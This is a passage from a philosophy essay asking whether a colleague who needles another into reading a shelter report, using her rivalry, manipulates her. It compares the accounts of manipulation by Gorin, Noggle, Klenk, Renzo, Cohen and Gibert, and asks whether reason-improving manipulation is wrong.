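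Levy's own standard doesn't clearly settle the question either. Rivalry may regularly help people prepare for debates, so it might count as part of reasoning on that kind of subject. But it also leads people to dismiss whatever their rivals accept. Cohen gives an everyday example where pride plainly gives no relevant reason. A little girl refuses to change out of her pyjamas, and her parent tells her that dressing faster than the parent will show that she is "truly a grown up". She has excellent reasons to get dressed, but winning a race has nothing to do with them.

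Fear of loss is a worse guide to the reasons a person has. In variant (b), Dana takes the report home because it is the last copy. Scarcity can be informative, for instance when a dish has sold out because other customers liked it. Here it gives Dana a reason to act soon if she means to read the report, but no reason to think the report is worth reading, especially if the office printed only three copies.

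Levy himself leaves room for this result. He describes a mechanism that evolved to give many false alarms because missing a danger used to do far more harm than a false alarm. The mechanism was useful but doesn't reliably track the truth, so he doesn't count it as part of reasoning. A nudge that used it might make people more sensitive to evidence on a particular occasion and still bypass their capacity to deliberate. An eagerness to grab whatever is running out would fit his description of the mechanism well.

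Of the levers, the fitting emotion in variant (a) suits Levy's argument best. Dana's unease draws her attention to people who will lose their beds, and their situation is a reason to read what they wrote. But an influence that gives someone a reason may still be manipulative. Replying to a critic in *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) agrees that such nudges may threaten people's autonomy without bypassing their reasoning, for example when someone uses them to deceive. He adds that the same is true of arguments.

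This concession is a problem for defenders of the bypass-or-subvert view. If Omar's well-timed remark about the residents gives Dana a reason and also manipulates her, he has manipulated her without bypassing anything, which the view rules out. Levy's argument therefore helps defenders only if Omar didn't manipulate Dana, and they need a separate argument for that claim.

### Bypassing as an explanation

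The least ambitious reply is to stop using bypassing to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that philosophers who write that manipulation bypasses reason do not always make clear whether they are defining manipulation or only describing it, perhaps in a way that partly explains why it is wrong. Theft, by comparison, is usually wrong partly because it leaves the owner worse off, and this remains a good explanation even though people can steal things the owner would never miss.

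Cohen rejects the bypass-or-subvert definition but has some sympathy with modest aims of this kind. He expects any account of social life to be somewhat vague, so he does not think a definition is refuted just because it fails to give necessary and sufficient conditions. On this reply, Dana's case is unusual, but officials who frighten the public into accepting a law and subliminal advertisers still do wrong because of what they do to people's reasoning.

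Levy's paper on the post-truth world sets out why bypassing might matter morally. We owe people a kind of respect as rational agents, and we show it by addressing them as such. People are responsible for what they do when they act in response to reasons, so going around their reason treats them as less than responsible. Addressing people's reason also gives them practice in using it. Dana misses some of this practice even when Omar's remark works perfectly. She thinks hard about the shelter, but she gets no better at deciding which reports deserve her time, and next month he may have to needle her again.

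The reply gives up the definition, so the defender needs some other way to tell which acts are manipulation. Showing that Omar didn't bypass Dana's reason would also no longer show that he didn't manipulate her.

Innocent ways of getting attention cause more trouble for the claim that bypassing reason explains why manipulation is wrong than they did for the definition. A necessary condition for manipulation can also apply to harmless acts without being false. But the explanation is in difficulty if bypassing also occurs in acts that are not wrong, such as highlighting a paragraph for a reader. The defender has to add something, perhaps that bypassing is objectionable only when it settles a question that the person would want to settle by judgment. Dana might well want to decide for herself how to spend an evening, while few people want to deliberate about whether to look up at a loud noise.

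Bypassing also doesn't explain everything that might be wrong in the committee case. If Omar steers Dana to the first part of the report, the main complaint against him is that he misled her by being selective. He could have done that without mentioning her rival.

### Cases without a lever

All of this concerns persuaders who use a bias, an emotion or a false impression to start a change. In Gorin's Trust Me, there is no step at which a bias takes over. Defenders of the bypass account can't answer it by pointing out that the speaker's arguments give reasons, because Gorin insists on that himself. They need a separate answer, such as that the hidden plan misleads the listener.

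Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a kind of case in which it is hard to accuse the persuader even of misleading. The persuader believes something true and well supported, and deliberately leaves out accurate information because it might lead the other person to the wrong conclusion.

Suppose that Omar never mentions the rival. Dana asks him for the report, and he gives her only the first part, on what happened after the other shelter closed. The second part truthfully lists the hostel places that have opened since then, but Omar knows that those hostels have now shut. If Dana read the list without knowing this, she would be 67 percent confident that closure is harmless. Someone who knew all the facts would give the list no weight and be 40 percent confident, as Dana is after reading only the first part.

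Omar hasn't exploited a bias or stirred up an emotion, and her rational capacities have worked as they should on what he gave her, though he could simply have told her that the hostels had shut. A defender of the bypass account must either explain how withholding a misleading list subverts her reason when it leads her to the conclusion that full information would have supported, or deny that this is manipulation, even if Breakey calls it that.

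## How do other accounts of manipulation classify these cases?

Philosophers dissatisfied with the bypass-or-subvert view have proposed other definitions of manipulation. Omar manipulates Dana in the basic case under some of these definitions, but only helps her under others. The answer can also depend on whether we apply the definition to her decision to read the report or to her vote.

### Influence that fails to track reasons

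Gorin has a definition of his own, which Cohen quotes in full. Its central idea is that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". One person manipulates another into doing or believing something if he influences her deliberately and without coercion, and at least one of four conditions holds:

- No good reason: he believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- Ulterior motive: he believes that she has sufficient reason to do it, but that isn't what motivates him.
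- Switched reason: her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to act on a different one.
- Unreliable means: he exploits a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons, such as a framing effect, a powerful default or background music with a known effect on her.

In the basic case, Omar makes his remark because he thinks Dana has good reason to read the report, but the remark works by making her feel competitive. If rivalry gives her a reason to read, such as not wanting to be at a disadvantage in the debate, he has replaced the good reason with a different one. If her rivalry is only a reaction, he has used an unreliable means, since the same remark might have kept her up reading a report on the town's drains. Gorin's account counts this as manipulation either way, so Gorin doesn't have to decide whether the remark works as a reason, the question that caused trouble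 for Levy's argument.

Gorin's wording seems to exclude the defence that Omar's influence tracks reasons because he makes such remarks only about reports that deserve Dana's time. Gorin has in mind means that "by their natures" do not reliably track reasons, and rivalry doesn't become more reliable because a well-meaning person exploits it. But on this reading Omar also manipulates Dana in variant (f), where she asked him to needle her, because the definition makes no exception for consent. It is odd to say that someone manipulates a colleague by doing what she asked.

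Case (a) is the only one in which Omar clearly does not manipulate her. Her unease about the residents is a response to a good reason for reading what they wrote, and the same reason motivates him. In (d), he has an ulterior motive, because he mentions the report only to help his side. The definition would classify (d) the same way if he had simply asked her to read the report and explained why it was relevant.

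One of Cohen's objections is that the condition about unreliable means covers far too much, since a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either. Gorin defends the condition by arguing that people should do the right thing because it is right, and that otherwise they are "detached" from an important part of reality. Cohen finds this ideal implausibly strict for everyday life.

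He also imagines a couple on a date who realise early on that they are not a match. Stuck together for a while, they discuss abstract ideas to fill the silence, and each picks up a few beliefs from the other's bad arguments. Cohen takes this to meet the condition about lacking a good reason, although neither has manipulated the other. The example is not quite convincing, because the condition requires people to believe that their own arguments are bad, and people who argue carelessly may not.

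Cohen uses Michael's advice to Rachel to argue that the definition also misses some cases of manipulation. Michael has no ulterior motive and gives Rachel the same reason that moves him, yet Cohen thinks he manipulates her. Gorin could answer that Michael's flat voice is an unreliable means of influence.

The two stories about David and Dina are harder to answer. Cohen sees manipulation only where David approaches Dina unasked, although his ulterior motive is the same in both. Cohen complains that the definition doesn't tell us which condition to apply to which story. Read literally, however, the definition makes David a manipulator in both, since meeting any one condition is enough. That is worse for Gorin, because if Dana had asked Omar what to read before the vote, and he had named the report because it would help his side, few people would call his answer manipulation.

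The definition is therefore too broad. It also makes manipulation that improves reasoning easy to find, because none of its conditions concerns how well the target reasons afterwards.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from eight varied cases, including Iago's plot against Othello, a friend's sulking and a trick that students supposedly played on the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The students paid attention only when Skinner stepped towards the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle suggests that all such manipulators try to lead their victims astray by moving their beliefs, desires or emotions further from the ideals for those states.

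A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant. A desire should fit what the person believes she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to how much they matter.

Noggle applies these ideals as the influencer sees them. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says, and it means people can always know whether they are manipulating. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this, and adds that the man's conduct may be worse than manipulation.

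On this account, whether a technique is manipulative in a given case depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move someone. Suppose a friend describes starving children vividly so that you give their suffering the weight it deserves. She appeals to your feelings, but Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation. In a later formulation that Cohen quotes, the question is whether the influencer is "trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making situation".

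Omar passes this test in the basic case, since he wants Dana to base her decision on good information. He also passes in (a), in (b), where he mentions the last copy, and in (d), where he needs her to weigh the report properly. Noggle's account fits (f) particularly well because Dana, like the patient whose conditioning Noggle regards as therapy, is getting help to do what she already believes she ought to do.

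Noggle does count the lie in (c) as manipulation, because he counts every lie as manipulation. Dana ends up with a worse belief about her rival but reasons better about the shelter, so even on Noggle's account manipulation can improve someone's reasoning about the question at hand. Omar also manipulates her if he steers her to only the first part of the report, because Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation.

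Another of Noggle's examples makes the basic case look more like manipulation. While Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her that her employer may lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Noggle considers this manipulative because it draws her attention to something irrelevant to the decision. Omar also draws Dana's attention to something of little relevance, since her rival has nothing to do with the shelter. But Jack wants the anxiety to settle the matter, whereas Omar wants the rivalry to lead Dana to facts that can settle it. Whether Omar manipulates Dana therefore depends on whether we judge the sting of the rivalry alone or her whole situation.

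Noggle has since revised the theory. In a 2025 book, which he summarises in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Tricks induce faulty beliefs, emotions or other mental states, while pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. He includes akrasia to account for nagging and peer pressure, which don't seem to trick anyone.

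Suppose Dana had judged that she should spend the evening on the town budget, and Omar's remark drove her to the residents' report anyway. She would have made a mistake, by her own judgment, about how to use her time, and then reasoned well about the shelter. According to the 2025 account too, Omar would have manipulated her.

Pressure probably does not always work through akrasia. A parent who gives in and buys a nagging teenager a phone may sensibly judge that a quiet house is worth the money.

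The encyclopedia quotes Jason Hanna's suggestion that manipulators, at least of certain types, intentionally use nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". If this definition covered every case, influence that improves the target's reasoning would never count as manipulation.

### Can a good result excuse the method?

Cohen argues that Noggle pays too much attention to the outcome of an influence and too little to the process. One of his examples is the therapist Freud describes, who covertly stands in for the patient's parent. Cohen thinks the therapist manipulates the patient even if this helps her.

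Cohen's other example is a rebuke for a real wrong. Noggle wrote that trying to make people feel guilty about something clearly immoral does not seem manipulative. Cohen agrees that it usually isn't. But societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, for which offences, in what words, and how hard the critic may press the lesson. A critic who ignores these norms can manipulate someone into feeling guilt that is entirely deserved.

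Noggle has a fairly good answer to both examples. The therapist knows that the patient's love is really for her parent when he draws it towards himself. He is deliberately producing an inappropriate emotion, which is manipulation on Noggle's 1996 definition, whatever good it does later. As for the rebuke, rubbing it in usually means making people feel more guilt than they deserve or dwell on it for too long, and Noggle counts both as faults. If the guilt is exactly right, the critic may still be cruel, but Noggle allows that people can offer counsel in a pushy or cruel way without manipulating anyone.

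However, the answer about Freud works only if deliberately producing a fault along the way is enough for manipulation, even when the overall effect is good. Dana's sting may be such a fault, because it makes her rival matter too much to her. If so, Omar would be a manipulator in the basic case after all. If Noggle instead judges by the overall effect, neither Omar nor Freud's therapist is a manipulator. The therapist does interfere far more deeply with his patient's feelings than Omar does with Dana's, as Noggle might point out, but the 1996 definition doesn't make manipulation a matter of degree.

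### Not caring whether the target sees the reasons

Klenk thinks people are manipulators because of something they fail to care about, and that the trouble comes from looking for something they intend to do. Manipulators choose a method because it works, not because it will help the target see her reasons. He compares them to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true.

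A method "reveals reasons", in Klenk's terms, if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognise those reasons. It needn't be an argument, since a picture, an insinuation or a display of emotion may have the same effect. An influencer avoids manipulation only if both of these statements are true of him:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, he would have chosen a different one.
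- If he had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to her.

In the basic case, Omar mentions the rival because he wants Dana to reason well about the shelter. If he had expected her to hunt for her rival's mistakes instead, he would have tried something else. He therefore seems to avoid manipulating her, at least in her thinking about the shelter. He is more careless about her decision to read the report, since he doesn't mind whether she sees why it deserves an evening. If he is only trying to get her to read it, Klenk's account implies that he manipulates her.

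Of the variants, Klenk's account handles (e) best. Noggle's account has difficulty with it because Omar isn't trying to lead Dana astray and just doesn't care how she reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar point by Marcia Baron, who thinks an aim combined with recklessness about how to achieve it is enough for manipulation. Dana happens to read carefully, so on Klenk's account this is manipulation that improves her reasoning, though only by luck.

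Variant (d) shows that Klenk's explanation of his idea does not match his formal statements. He explains that manipulators may reveal reasons when that is the most effective method, but never as a final end. Omar fits this description in (d), since he wants Dana to weigh the report well only because it will help him win. Yet both formal statements are true of him. If the remark had not led her to weigh the report, it would not have served his purpose, and he would have chosen another method.

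The same problem arises for the politician who gives good but insincere arguments about the environment. Klenk wants to call her a manipulator, but if her arguments worked only by revealing reasons, she would have dropped them had they revealed none. He adds the second statement to deal with such cases, after imagining someone who can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. But proofs reveal reasons to Spock whenever anyone uses them, so the second statement is also true.

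Klenk would do better to rely on his explanation, but he would then have to say what is wrong with a company that puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. He denies that this is manipulation, although the company presumably reveals reasons in order to sell the medicine.

Accounts of what manipulators do may also fail to explain what happens to their targets. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates the two questions and proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. To show that the resulting belief needn't be faulty, he imagines that Desdemona really has been unfaithful to Othello. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain about how Iago gave it to him.

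In variant (c), Omar's lie arguably does Dana an injustice, and it explains why she read the report. She can therefore complain as Othello does, even though Omar cared about her reasoning and she reasoned well. In the basic case, we would have to decide whether his remark wronged her before we could decide whether he manipulated her, so the definition doesn't help anyone who hopes to answer the first question by answering the second.

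### The wrong reason and the unshared reason

Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes from a 2025 paper, is closer to Gorin's. He holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, to make those efforts fall short. People fall short if they don't do what they have reason to do, but also if they do it for the wrong reason. Renzo denies that this bypasses anything, because manipulators use the target's capacity to act for reasons.

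Dana has good reason to read the report, but she reads it because of her rival. Omar would have been happy for her to read it for its own sake, but he didn't expect her to, so his plan depended on her acting for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, he therefore manipulates her into reading it in the basic case and in (b), (c), (d) and (e), but not in (a), where she acts for the right reason. Case (f) is less clear, because Omar is supporting an effort she has already made to get her reading done. He doesn't manipulate her vote in the basic case, because she casts it on the evidence. The account therefore allows that one remark can lead someone to respond badly to her reasons for reading and well to her reasons for voting.

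The encyclopedia's objection is that there are many kinds of reasons, such as moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones, so we need to know which of them manipulators interfere with. This matters more once we consider what Dana would have done without Omar. She had good reason to read the report but would not have read it at all. Reading it for the wrong reason is surely better than not reading it, so Omar brought her closer to what her objective reasons required. But if only the reasons she was aware of count, she may have had none to read the report, in which case he led her away from what her reasons required. Renzo could reply that falling short of her reasons is enough for manipulation, even if she would have fallen further short without Omar. That keeps the verdict, but it means that people can manipulate others by getting them to respond better to their reasons than they otherwise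 would have.

According to the encyclopedia, the political theorist Keith Dowding sets out ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy rather than defining manipulation directly. Under these conditions, persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This suggests that people manipulate when they break these conditions.

In the basic case, Omar presumably doesn't care what Dana's rival reads, so he appeals to an emotion he doesn't share. In (a), he meets the conditions if the residents' situation troubles him too, but not if he only pretends it does. The lie in (c) plainly violates the conditions, because he offers a reason he knows is false. In (d) and (e), he again appeals to a rivalry that means nothing to him. He does so in (f) too, but only because Dana asked him to, and it is doubtful that conditions for honest persuasion should apply to such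 a service.

The conditions are too strict if we read them literally. An atheist on the committee might remind a churchgoing colleague that her church asks its members to shelter the homeless. He doesn't accept the church's authority, but if he says so openly, he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. Dowding and Oprea could answer that the persuader need only consider the reason suitable, even if other considerations weigh more heavily with him. The atheist would still fail the conditions, because he gives church teaching no weight, unless it is enough that he thinks the reason suitable for her.

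The conditions are also too lenient about shared faults. Suppose Omar, like Dana, can't resist the last copy of anything. When he tells her in (b) that only one copy is left, he appeals to a feeling he shares and a consideration that would move him too. The conditions therefore don't count him as manipulative, although he exploits the same bias. They clear Noggle's sincere racist for a similar reason. Sincere people aren't cynical, but they may still be exploiting a weakness they share with their target.

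### Operating someone like a machine

Cohen doubts that any definition of the usual kind will succeed. In his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, manipulation is a cluster concept, which means that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples more or less closely. The metaphor that holds the cluster together is "mechanification", or operating a person as one would a mechanism. The resemblance is greater the more of these features an influence has:

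- The influencer intends to treat the target in this mechanical way.
- He gets into her head.
- He exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- He isn't open about what he is doing.
- The influence has effects that she doesn't want.
- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

None of these features is necessary, and most of them come in degrees. In the basic case, Omar understands how Dana's mind works, exploits a weakness in it and keeps quiet about why he mentioned her rival. But she has little reason to regret the effects, and colleagues say such things to one another all the time. So he manipulates her to some extent. Case (f) involves the same weakness, but she knows about the arrangement and wants its effects, so it resembles manipulation much less.

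The lie in (c) is a strong case because Omar chooses it to suit Dana's rivalry. Cohen does not count every lie as manipulation, and describes a man named Smith who is asked by a passer-by whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Noggle would say that Smith manipulates the passer-by. Cohen disagrees, because Smith pays no attention to how the passer-by's mind works. Smith also never seeks the kind of control over the passer-by that Omar gains over Dana.

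Because Cohen emphasises this kind of skill, Cohen's account treats (e) differently from Klenk's. For Klenk, Omar is a manipulator because he is careless. On Cohen's account, his carelessness may make him slightly less of one than in the basic case, where he thought about how Dana would react. Practised and thoughtless flatterers can both be manipulative, so each account seems to take one familiar kind of manipulator as the model for the rest.

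An obvious objection to a cluster concept is that it gives no definite answer in the cases where people want one. It also counts a great deal as manipulation. As the encyclopedia notes, Cohen includes many harmless ways of easing social awkwardness, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad, which fits poorly with the blame the word usually carries. Cohen can reply that the competing definitions don't really settle hard cases either, because we have to know already which motives and faults matter before we can apply them. His two stories about David and Dina support this reply.

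### Process, outcome or attitude?

The table shows whether, on each account, Omar manipulates Dana into reading the report. The entries for Noggle and Klenk are based on his aims for her thinking about the shelter, and on the assumption that he doesn't share her rivalry or her liking for scarce things.

| Account | Basic case | (a) Fitting emotion | (b) Last copy | (c) Lie | (d) Helps his side | (e) Wants only her vote | (f) She asked him to |
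|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noggle | No | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Klenk | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Renzo | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Dowding and Oprea | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Cohen | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Strongly | Partly | Partly | Slightly |

Every account in the table allows manipulation to improve someone's reasoning in at least one variant. Noggle's account allows this only when the mistake is about something other than the question the target ends up thinking about, as with the lie about the rival.

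The accounts differ mainly over whether manipulation depends on the process of influence, its outcome or the influencer's attitude. Comparing cases that differ in only one of these respects helps to separate the accounts. In (a), a different emotion moves Dana, but she reads just as well and Omar's attitude is the same as in the basic case. In (e), only Omar's attitude is different. If Dana's rivalry distorts her reading, the outcome is worse, but Omar's remark and attitude stay the same.

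Gorin's condition about unreliable means and Renzo's concern with wrong reasons make the process matter, so they separate the basic case from (a). Klenk's account separates the basic case from (e). None of the six accounts makes the classification depend entirely on how well Dana actually reads.

Cohen presents Noggle as judging by outcomes, but this isn't quite right about the 1996 paper. In that paper, Noggle judges by the outcome the influencer intends, which is a matter of attitude. If Omar means to help Dana and she reads badly, he has tried to improve her situation and failed. Noggle asks whether the influencer wants the target to end up thinking well, while Klenk asks whether he cares that his method helps her do so.

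This weakens Cohen's argument that formal conditions can't define manipulation. He shows that the process alone doesn't determine whether an act is manipulative, because Maimonides's teacher misleads his students without manipulating them, while the debater who presents a valid proof to confuse his listener does manipulate him. He uses Freud's therapist to show that the outcome alone doesn't determine it either, and he rejects the idea that manipulation must involve both a faulty process and a faulty outcome. But he doesn't consider attitude as a separate possibility at this point. Attitude would explain two of his examples rather well, because the teacher wants his students to understand, while the debater doesn't care whether his listener does.

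Attitude can't explain everything, though. In both the basic case and (e), Dana hears the same remark, feels the same sting and spends the same evening with the report. If she later learned what Omar had wanted in each case, she would think much worse of him in the case where he cared only about her vote. But a complaint that he had played on her rivalry would be equally true in both. Attitude seems to matter most when we ask whether Omar is manipulative, and process when we ask what he did to Dana. Klenk and Gorin may disagree partly because they prioritize different questions.

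Some of the disagreement is real, however. Omar acts manipulatively in the basic case on Gorin's definition, but probably not on Klenk's. Gorin's verdict on Dana's decision to read is more plausible, because Omar relied on a weakness that had little to do with the report's merits, and his good intentions don't change that. But the manipulation is mild, and calling it tactful encouragement isn't an obvious mistake.

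Anne Barnhill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, thinks that agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less in practice than identifying which feature of an influence leads people to call it manipulative and asking whether that feature is objectionable. In the basic case, the features are that Omar exploited Dana's rivalry and that he didn't tell her why he had mentioned her rival.

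## Is it wrong to manipulate someone into reasoning better?

Suppose Omar does manipulate Dana when he mentions her rival, as several of the definitions imply. She spends only an evening reading the residents' report carefully, and she votes on better information than she would otherwise have had. If he has still done something wrong, it can hardly be that he harmed her. Few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. If they were right, well-meant manipulation that succeeds would never be wrong in any respect, which most people find implausible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

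### Outweighed or cancelled

The difference between outweighing a wrong and cancelling the presumption against it also matters for promises. A friend who promised to meet you for lunch but misses it to drive an injured stranger to hospital should still ring you if she can, because her promise was only outweighed. If you had released her from it the day before, she would have nothing to explain.

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, draws the same distinction between exceptions, which outweigh the presumption that manipulation is wrong, and exemptions, which undercut it. Marcia Baron holds that presumption, and her view has room for both. On a view like hers, the presumption does not apply in some settings, such as a play that works on the audience's emotions or a game in which one player misdirects another. In other settings the wrong is real, though a good enough reason can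 outweigh it.

If the value of a well-informed vote only outweighs the wrong of manipulating Dana, Omar should first have looked for an honest way to get her to read the report. But if something cancels the presumption against manipulation, he may needle her even when a plain request would work just as well.

### Gorin's two conditions

Gorin thinks the doctor who reassures a depressed patient with a survival figure does nothing even pro tanto wrong. In a note, he gives two reasons without defending them at length: the patient is not sufficiently responsive to reasons, and the doctor aims at behaviour that good reasons support from the patient's own point of view.

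Dana's case meets the requirement about her own point of view, because she wants to make the right decision and the report bears on it. In variant (e), where Omar wants only her vote, it is doubtful that he meets even this requirement, because he does not know whether her own reasons support voting his way.

It is much harder to show that Dana is insufficiently responsive to reasons, since Omar could have asked her to read the report. He might answer that she knew the chair had read it and she didn't care. But nearly everyone ignores some good reasons every day. If ignoring one were enough, the condition would hold whenever a well-meaning manipulator had something useful to offer, so it would rule out almost nothing.

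Omar's plan also depends on Dana responding well to reasons once she starts reading, because the report wouldn't improve the reasoning of someone who couldn't respond to them. The condition can therefore apply to her only if she is unresponsive to the reasons for opening the report, even though she would respond to what it says.

That can happen. Suppose Omar has asked her three times, and each time she agreed that she ought to read it and then watched television. Her judgment is sound but her conduct doesn't follow it, which may also be true of the depressed patient. Gorin's condition is then arguably met. But suppose instead that she had thought about the request and declined because she expects the residents to exaggerate. She may be mistaken, but she has responded to the reasons as she sees them, and Omar would override her judgment if he then appealed to her rivalry. In the basic case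 he hasn't asked, so he doesn't know how she would respond, and Gorin's conditions don't excuse him.

### Tonya's decision to leave

The most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her life by her own judgment. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this explanation. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner, but she is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The entry doesn't specify the tactic, so suppose he makes her feel guilty about letting down the friends who helped her move out.

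Irving seems to be supporting Tonya's autonomy, and it is plausible that he does nothing wrong on balance. But it also seems that he should have preferred a non-manipulative way to help her, if there was one, which suggests that his tactic was pro tanto wrong. Anyone who holds that manipulation is wrong only when and because it undermines autonomy has to explain this. They could deny that Irving did anything wrong at all. According to the encyclopedia, it is more plausible that he undermined Tonya's autonomy in the short term, which makes the tactic pro tanto wrong, but increased it overall, which makes the tactic permissible. That answer won't satisfy people who think we may not reduce someone's autonomy even to increase it later.

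Dana's case is similar. She loses some control over her evening and gains a vote that better reflects what she cares about. But Irving holds Tonya to a decision she had already made, whereas Dana hadn't decided to read the report, so Omar can't say he was helping her carry out her decision.

The preference for an honest method is weaker evidence of a wrong than it seems, because the honest method might be better simply by doing more good. If Irving had gone over Tonya's reasons for leaving, they would have been fresh in her mind the next time she was tempted to go back, while guilt may wear off. Suppose instead that both methods would leave her equally safe and resolved. Most people would probably still want Irving to talk to her, but they would quickly drop that preference if talking meant even a small risk that she would go back that night. We would expect this if the tactic involved a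 real but minor wrong.

A minor wrong can still count against Omar, because he had an easy, honest alternative. He could have said, "Please read the residents' report before you vote." Irving, by contrast, is trying to keep someone away from an abuser and may have run out of things to say.

Omar has a justification that Irving lacks, because Dana's vote decides where other people sleep. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of paternalism, an act is paternalistic when its only justification is the good of the person affected, who would prefer not to be treated that way. Omar can also appeal to the residents' good. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare objection is that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose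 lives are directly at stake. In the shelter vote, those people are mainly the residents. Dana can raise the welfare objection only about her evening, though Omar may well not know what else she had planned for it.

### Is autonomy the issue?

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duties not to manipulate or deceive one another have "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation, because much of it is harmless and some is valuable. Her main example is courtship, which may require manipulation.

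Defenders of autonomy can reply that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve goals they have chosen for themselves. This reply works well for Omar's lie in variant (c), at least if Dana cares whether her rival is ahead of her. It doesn't work well for the basic case, where he leaves her with no false belief about the shelter, puts little pressure on her, and makes her better able to achieve her own goal of voting well. Buss's doubt is most convincing for manipulation that improves reasoning.

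Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because manipulators take over people's capacity to act for reasons and make it serve the manipulators' own ends. This fits variant (d) well, in which Omar needs Dana to think well because her thinking will help his side. Renzo extends the charge to benevolent manipulators. If I manipulate you so that you get what you want, he writes, "I am still imposing my end on you", because I have made it my end that you achieve your goal. I haven't treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

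Dana and Omar both want her to vote on good information, so she might ask what he has imposed on her. A colleague who asks her to read the report has the same aim, but she can refuse him or ask why it matters to him. Omar's remark doesn't sound like a request, so she can leave the report unopened but has no occasion to refuse him. Renzo's charge is fair if understood this way, but the wrong is then fairly small. It also seems to lie less in using Dana's reasoning, which any honest advocate does, than in not letting her know he is doing so.

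In her own summary, reprinted in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. She denies that it is wrong because it impairs or circumvents practical reasoning, or because it prevents people from acting autonomously. Her examples, as Parmer describes them, include a saleswoman who shows a customer the expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie, and a basketball player who taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. Both manipulators make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither does anything even pro tanto wrong.

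Gibert also considers a negotiator who plays on a hostage-taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender. Nobody owes the man an apology, and she takes this as a sign that manipulating him was not wrong at all, rather than wrong but outweighed by other reasons. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong unless something justifies it. He adds that many of the tactics in Gibert's examples from sales and sport are morally controversial. Where the tactics are permissible, he thinks the conventions of competition can explain why, since those conventions make possible things that people value, such as the pleasure of a game.

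Parmer's most serious objection is that Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference. In one case she discusses, Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall, and truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only dated tall men. Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it ad hoc to assert this right while denying that there is a right not to be manipulated.

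Even so, Gibert's view classifies the committee cases rather well. Omar infringes a familiar right if he lies to Dana, and probably also if he gives her half a report as though it were the whole. In the basic case, it is hard to name a right he infringes. Dana could still reasonably make the mild complaint that he could have just asked her, which Gibert's view leaves out. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and this accounts for the complaint better. A running coach who mentions a rival's times does what his runner expects of him, but colleagues who share a decision normally tell one another what they want.

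Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no relevant wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. But every act of manipulation might still have at least one such feature, just as every illness is bad for the patient although no symptom is common to all illnesses. To rule this out, Cohen needs an example of manipulation with no wrong-making feature. He also defends manipulation as a "social lubricant" for situations where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. That defense would help Omar if Dana bristles at being told what to read, but he would need some reason to think she does.

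### When Dana thanks Omar

Suppose that after the vote Dana finds out why Omar mentioned her rival, and thanks him. Her thanks don't settle whether he acted wrongly, because his influence helped to produce them. Someone indoctrinated by a sect may be sincerely grateful to it, but his gratitude is no defence of the sect, because the indoctrination would have made him grateful however badly the sect had treated him.

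Dana's thanks are evidence that Omar treated her acceptably only if people who are treated acceptably say thank you more often than people who are not. Suppose people in her position say thank you nine times in ten whether or not they were treated acceptably. The ratio is then 1 to 1, so by the rule for revising odds that Dana could use on the report, her thanks should not change anyone's opinion of Omar. If badly treated people said thank you only three times in ten, the ratio would be 3 to 1, and her thanks would be some evidence in his favor.

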